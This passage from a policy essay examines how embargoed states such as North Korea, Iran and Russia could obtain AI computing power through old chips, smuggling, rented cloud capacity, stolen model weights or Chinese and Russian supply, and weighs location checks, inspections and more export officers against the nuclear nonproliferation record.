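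An embargo's benefit comes only from the part of the delay that it causes. If it keeps a regime from running a million AI scientists for five years, it could be worth $50 billion on these figures. If the regime needs only one copy of an open model and already has eight suitable chips, the embargo causes no delay. Any delay then depends on when the developer publishes the model's weights and whether it removes the dangerous knowledge first.

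## How an embargoed state could still obtain AI

North Korea already has chips that can run an AI model, though the ones its scientists report using are about ten years old. Their papers are some of the best public evidence of what a small embargoed state has, so any estimate of such states' AI resources is rough.

### What North Korea, Iran and Russia have now

South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy studied AI papers that North Korean scientists published in international journals between 2023 and 2026. The scientists had used two Nvidia processors, the Tesla P100 and the GeForce RTX 2070, and a Qualcomm phone chip, all released between 2016 and 2018. The Taiwanese journalist 羅 (2026) reports in *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* ("From speech synthesis to facial recognition") that this equipment was enough to recognise faces, synthesise speech and track moving objects. The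 institute suspects that the chips arrived second-hand or through third countries. It found no proof of a large AI data centre.

A P100 performs about a fiftieth as many 16-bit operations a second as an H100 and has 16 gigabytes of memory. A laboratory would need at least 15 of them to hold Qwen3-235B, the open-weight model in the earlier examples, and it would wait a long time for answers. North Korea could probably run a good model this way, but the papers contain no evidence that it could run thousands of copies.

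The papers may understate what North Korea has, because a weapons laboratory with smuggled H100s would have no reason to disclose them in a foreign journal. The country may also exaggerate what its systems can do. Choi Hyun-gyu, a South Korean specialist, calls it a resource-constrained "fast follower" that adapts foreign open-source models to weak hardware, according to 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026) ("Even a developer of champion Go software"). But he adds that somebody needs to check the performance it claims. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) warned that assessments of the country's abilities would arguably be "extremely speculative".

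The political scientist Kim Sang-bae thinks North Korea can't develop cutting-edge models because it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity. In *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim worries instead about small models in drones and missiles, which North Korea demonstrated in October 2026.

In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had set up software for running AI models on its own machines. Reuters could not verify the report (Raj, *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools to automate cyberattacks*). If Genians is right, the group could escape the monitoring that let Anthropic and Google catch other state hackers. The software can run small models on ordinary computers, so the report is only weak evidence that Kimsuky has advanced chips.

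Even less is public about Iran. Its best-known supercomputer, Simorgh, opened in 2021 with a claimed speed of 0.56 petaflops, which about eight H100s could match at the same numerical precision. Iran may have since bought better equipment, and may have lost some in the 2026 war.

Russia has much more. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the technology company Yandex had built three supercomputers containing more than 3,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 servers designed for advanced AI chips to Russia in five months, for about $300 million. If each server held its full eight chips, Russia received nearly 9,000 chips through one intermediary. That is far too few to compete with the largest American data centres but enough to run a very large number of copies of an open-weight model.

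### Smuggled chips

Most of what outsiders know about chip smuggling comes from American prosecutions over exports to China. The Department of Justice (2026) counts 17 defendants in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, and values the chips they allegedly smuggled at billions of dollars.

The largest case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers. Prosecutors say that a senior vice president and two associates had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers, and that at least $510 million of them went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). At roughly $300,000 for an eight-chip server, $510 million would buy about 13,600 chips. Super Micro was not charged, and it says the men broke its rules.

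A Florida case is a better guide to what a small state might need. Prosecutors accuse four people of exporting about 400 A100s in two shipments through a company that claimed to deal in real estate, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. Four A100s of the larger-memory type can hold Qwen3-235B, so 400 of them could run a hundred copies, each serving several users at once. Investigators stopped two later shipments, which included 50 H200s, but the first two had already carried enough chips to supply several weapons laboratories.

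The best-known investigation, and the least settled, concerns Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that rents out computing power. Megaspeed has bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips and equipment since 2023, according to CNN's reporting in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. American officials suspect it of passing chips to unauthorised buyers in China. The Department of Justice confirmed in November 2026 that it was leading a criminal investigation, but announced no charges. Megaspeed says it takes export law seriously and has hired an American law firm to check its compliance.

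Renting computing power to Chinese companies was often legal, unlike smuggling chips into China. Megaspeed's purchases are therefore weak evidence of how many chips anyone smuggled.

Nobody has a reliable total for the AI chips smuggled into China. A 2025 CNAS paper estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that one of the paper's authors now thinks smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely make up almost half of China's AI computing power. The earlier estimate's wide range is a reason to treat the newer figure as an informed guess too.

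These cases all involve China, which has rich companies, busy ports and thousands of legitimate importers. North Korea has none of these, so it would probably struggle to smuggle 140,000 chips or find the electricity to run them. But it could settle for a much smaller system. The New York Times reported on about 500 procurement records in which Chinese military units sought Nvidia hardware, and an Nvidia spokesperson replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*. That is a fair reply to the fear of a rival to the best American models, but it doesn't address the fear that a laboratory will use AI for advice.

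### Rented computing power

A regime that rents chips doesn't have to move them across a border or find the electricity to run them. Chinese companies, for example, lease about 65 percent of data centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A White House adviser said Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

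Researchers at the Stimson Center warned in 2024 that North Korea could use shell companies to rent computing power from public cloud providers, though they accused no particular provider, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Think tank warns North Korea could use public cloud providers*. There is still no documented case of North Korea renting a large number of advanced chips, but its agents are practised at the deception this would require. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) reports that they have opened accounts under false identities on platforms that check their customers.

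An embargoed state could afford to rent the chips. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, eight cost about $210,000 a year. The 22,000 chips that might support a million artificial researchers would cost about $580 million a year, which is less than North Korean hackers stole in a single cryptocurrency theft in February 2025. But renting 22,000 chips would make the state one of the largest customers in the business, and the seller would want to know who it was. The new American rule on remote access also legally requires sellers to ask, but only above about 750 H100s.

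Renting computing power also leaves the regime dependent on a provider that can close the account without warning, and an intelligence service might read what is on the machines. The regime would have reason to keep its most secret weapons research off them, so renting suits hacking and ordinary research better than designing a pathogen.

### Stolen model weights

There is no well-documented public case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, but model weights have leaked and other AI secrets have been stolen. In 2023 Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. In 2024 an employee of one of the French company Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 but reportedly did not reach the systems that held its models. American prosecutors charged a former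 Google engineer in 2024 with taking files about the company's AI chips and data centres.

A spy agency that stole model weights would keep quiet, and its victim might never notice, so this record can't rule out such a theft. In 2024, RAND researchers listed 38 kinds of attack on model weights and described five levels of security. The fifth was meant to withstand the most determined efforts of the most capable states, and the researchers thought companies would probably need their governments' help to reach it.

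North Korea has an unusual advantage in getting inside AI companies, since thousands of its citizens work remotely for foreign employers under false names. 38 North describes one who used an AI model to answer questions in a job interview with an AI company and attracted interest from about 20 other companies the same day, all for AI-related work. Most of these workers are there to earn money, but some have permission to steal intellectual property. An ordinary remote programmer is unlikely to have access to the weights of a leading model, but might still learn how the company protects them or who does have access.

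The size of the file helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, each compressed to half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. A thief could copy that in about 11 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second. If the company limited outgoing data from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit a second, the same theft would take 46 days, leaving more time to notice it.

Stealing a model helps an embargoed state only to the extent that the model is better than those anyone can download. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on general tests, so a North Korean spy who stole the best closed model would gain roughly that much time, perhaps more in biology. The theft would become far more valuable if Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their best models.

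A regime that steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, so better security at AI companies and a chip embargo reinforce each other most against a regime that wants a large workforce of AI systems doing research. Neither measure does much to stop a regime that is content to run one downloaded model on a few old processors.

### China as supplier or partner

China makes AI chips and borders North Korea, so it could undermine an embargo more easily than any smuggler could. American officials have approved the sale of about 880,000 less advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times, but conditions on both sides have held up deliveries. North Korea would have 880 of these chips if all of them were delivered and one in a thousand ended up there.

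Dealers inside China already sell chips with little regard for American rules. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research and has been on an American blacklist since 2001, bought two H200s from a local dealer for $123,000. Cybernews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* describes the purchase, which Reuters uncovered. Together, two H200s have 282 gigabytes of memory, enough to run Qwen3-235B. A North Korean trading company in China could presumably find a dealer too, and would be less likely to publish a record of the purchase.

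The Chinese government has reasons to stop chips from reaching North Korea, at least on a large scale. In 2017 it voted for a UN resolution that bans sales of electrical machinery, including chips, to North Korea. The United States has responded to North Korea's weapons by placing missile defences and more warships near China, and the weapons have also strengthened South Korean and Japanese politicians who want their countries to have nuclear weapons. An engineered disease that escaped from a North Korean laboratory would probably reach China first. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot are also short of chips, and sending servers to North Korea would leave fewer for them.

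Beijing has treated North Korea's nuclear weapons as a lesser evil than the collapse of the North Korean government. It has enforced sanctions unevenly, and in 2022 it joined Russia in vetoing new ones. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) documents that Chinese researchers have continued to write AI papers with North Koreans, even though a 2016 UN resolution restricts scientific cooperation. It also found co-authors in the United States and South Korea, so the problem is partly that some universities don't check who their researchers work with.

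China would probably refuse to help North Korea build a data centre with 20,000 chips, which it would almost certainly notice, but it is much less likely to search every lorry for a single server. Persuading China to stop publishing open-weight models would be harder still, because Chinese companies use them to win customers and influence abroad. The United States would also be asking China to help with an embargo while trying to keep chips from China itself. China might offer more help if the United States presented North Korea as a separate problem, but American officials would have to accept that some cooperation depended on Chinese chips and inspectors.

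Russia has less reason to hold back. It needs North Korean ammunition and soldiers, and the two countries' 2024 agreement includes cooperation on AI, according to NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*. Russia's chip shortage limits what it can give away, but it could still spare a few dozen servers or let North Korean scientists use machines in Russia.

### Location checks, inspections and more officers

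After the Megaspeed reports, Nvidia said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool, according to The Korea Times. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips. Such checks would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, because thousands of servers would have sent locations in the wrong country or stopped sending them.

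A smuggler can keep a chip offline so that it can't report anything. The missing reports are then the only clue, and somebody has to investigate them soon. The chip will also keep working unless it needs regular permission to run. Checks on new chips don't cover the millions of older ones already in use, including the A100s in the Florida case. They also can't show who is renting a chip that is where it should be.

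**Inspections.** Visits to data centres work well for detecting large diversions of chips. Suppose a data centre bought 8,000 chips and has secretly sold 800 of them. An inspector who asks to see 30 chips, picked at random by serial number, has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner had sold only eight, the inspector would have to check about 2,500 chips for a 95 percent chance. An eight-chip server is enough for a weapons laboratory, and no realistic inspection would reliably detect the loss of one.

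The inspector also has to look at the actual chips. The FBI says the defendants in the Super Micro case set up bogus equipment to pass audits. Officials then have to act on what they find. BIS officers and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month that Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. Megaspeed still imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after that ban, according to Bloomberg findings relayed in Stanciuc (2026), *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* reports that Nvidia has argued the Commerce Department allowed it to ship to the company. If so, the failure was in the decision made after the inspection.

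Hiring more export control officers is probably the best value of the three. CNAS reported in 2025 that BIS had only one for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Assuming each costs $300,000 a year, a hundred more would cost $30 million a year, or about 6 percent of the value of the servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case. The officers could follow up on silent chips, visit warehouses and question first-time buyers, but they would have little power over a dealer in a Chinese border town.

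All three measures would make a large North Korean data centre less likely, and none would reliably stop a small purchase.

### How far chips resemble uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard chips as they guard enriched uranium. In an appendix on the analogy, Sastry and colleagues suggest that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, because both do the processing. In their comparison, the data centre is the enrichment plant and the data is the material that passes through it.

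Advanced chips share some of the features that make nuclear technology easier to control. Both need large investments and equipment that is hard to make, and officials can measure the quality of both. Nuclear inspectors largely record where material is and check that none has gone missing, and chip inspectors could do the same. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making advanced ones depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

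Inspectors rely on radiation detectors to find uranium, but these can't pick out AI chips at a port because chips emit no radiation. Almost every large company wants AI chips, whereas enriched uranium has few uses. A government can also train a model over the internet in somebody else's data centre, which it can't do with uranium enrichment.

Sastry and colleagues point to published weights as another significant difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Someone with a bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium to build the bomb. A model's weights are closer to the finished product, so controls that begin after publication come too late.

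### What the nuclear record shows

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties, inspections and export controls helped limit the spread, as did American security guarantees, which gave allies less reason to build their own bombs. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure. The United States can't put the same pressure on North Korea, which doesn't rely on American protection.

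North Korea is the clearest failure of the system, but it got its first bomb without smugglers. It trained scientists in the Soviet Union, mined its own uranium and modelled its Yongbyon reactor on a design that Britain had made public. That reactor produced the plutonium for its first test. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who ran an international black market in nuclear technology, later helped it pursue a second route, uranium enrichment. Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf wrote that Khan had supplied about two dozen centrifuges. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said contained 2,000.

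A country can build a simple nuclear reactor from old plans, but an embargoed state could not make advanced chips this way. China has spent many billions of dollars and still can't match the best foreign chip factories. In this respect, an embargo on chips should work better than the controls on nuclear technology did.

Smuggling is a bigger problem for chip controls than for nuclear controls, because chips are easier to use once they arrive. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from A. Q. Khan, but it never built a working enrichment plant because its engineers lacked the skill to assemble and run thousands of delicate machines together. Western governments intercepted a shipment in 2003, and Libya gave up its programme that December. A smuggled AI server, by contrast, works when someone plugs it in, and free software will run a model on it the same day. Training a frontier model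 on thousands of chips is more like running an enrichment plant, since it takes experienced engineers as well as hardware.

The nuclear system also took decades to build, and governments mostly strengthened it after something had gone wrong. Inspectors gained wider powers in the 1990s because Iraq had hidden so much from them. Sastry and colleagues would like governments to act earlier with AI, before capable models are widely available, though it is too late to do that for models that anyone can already download.
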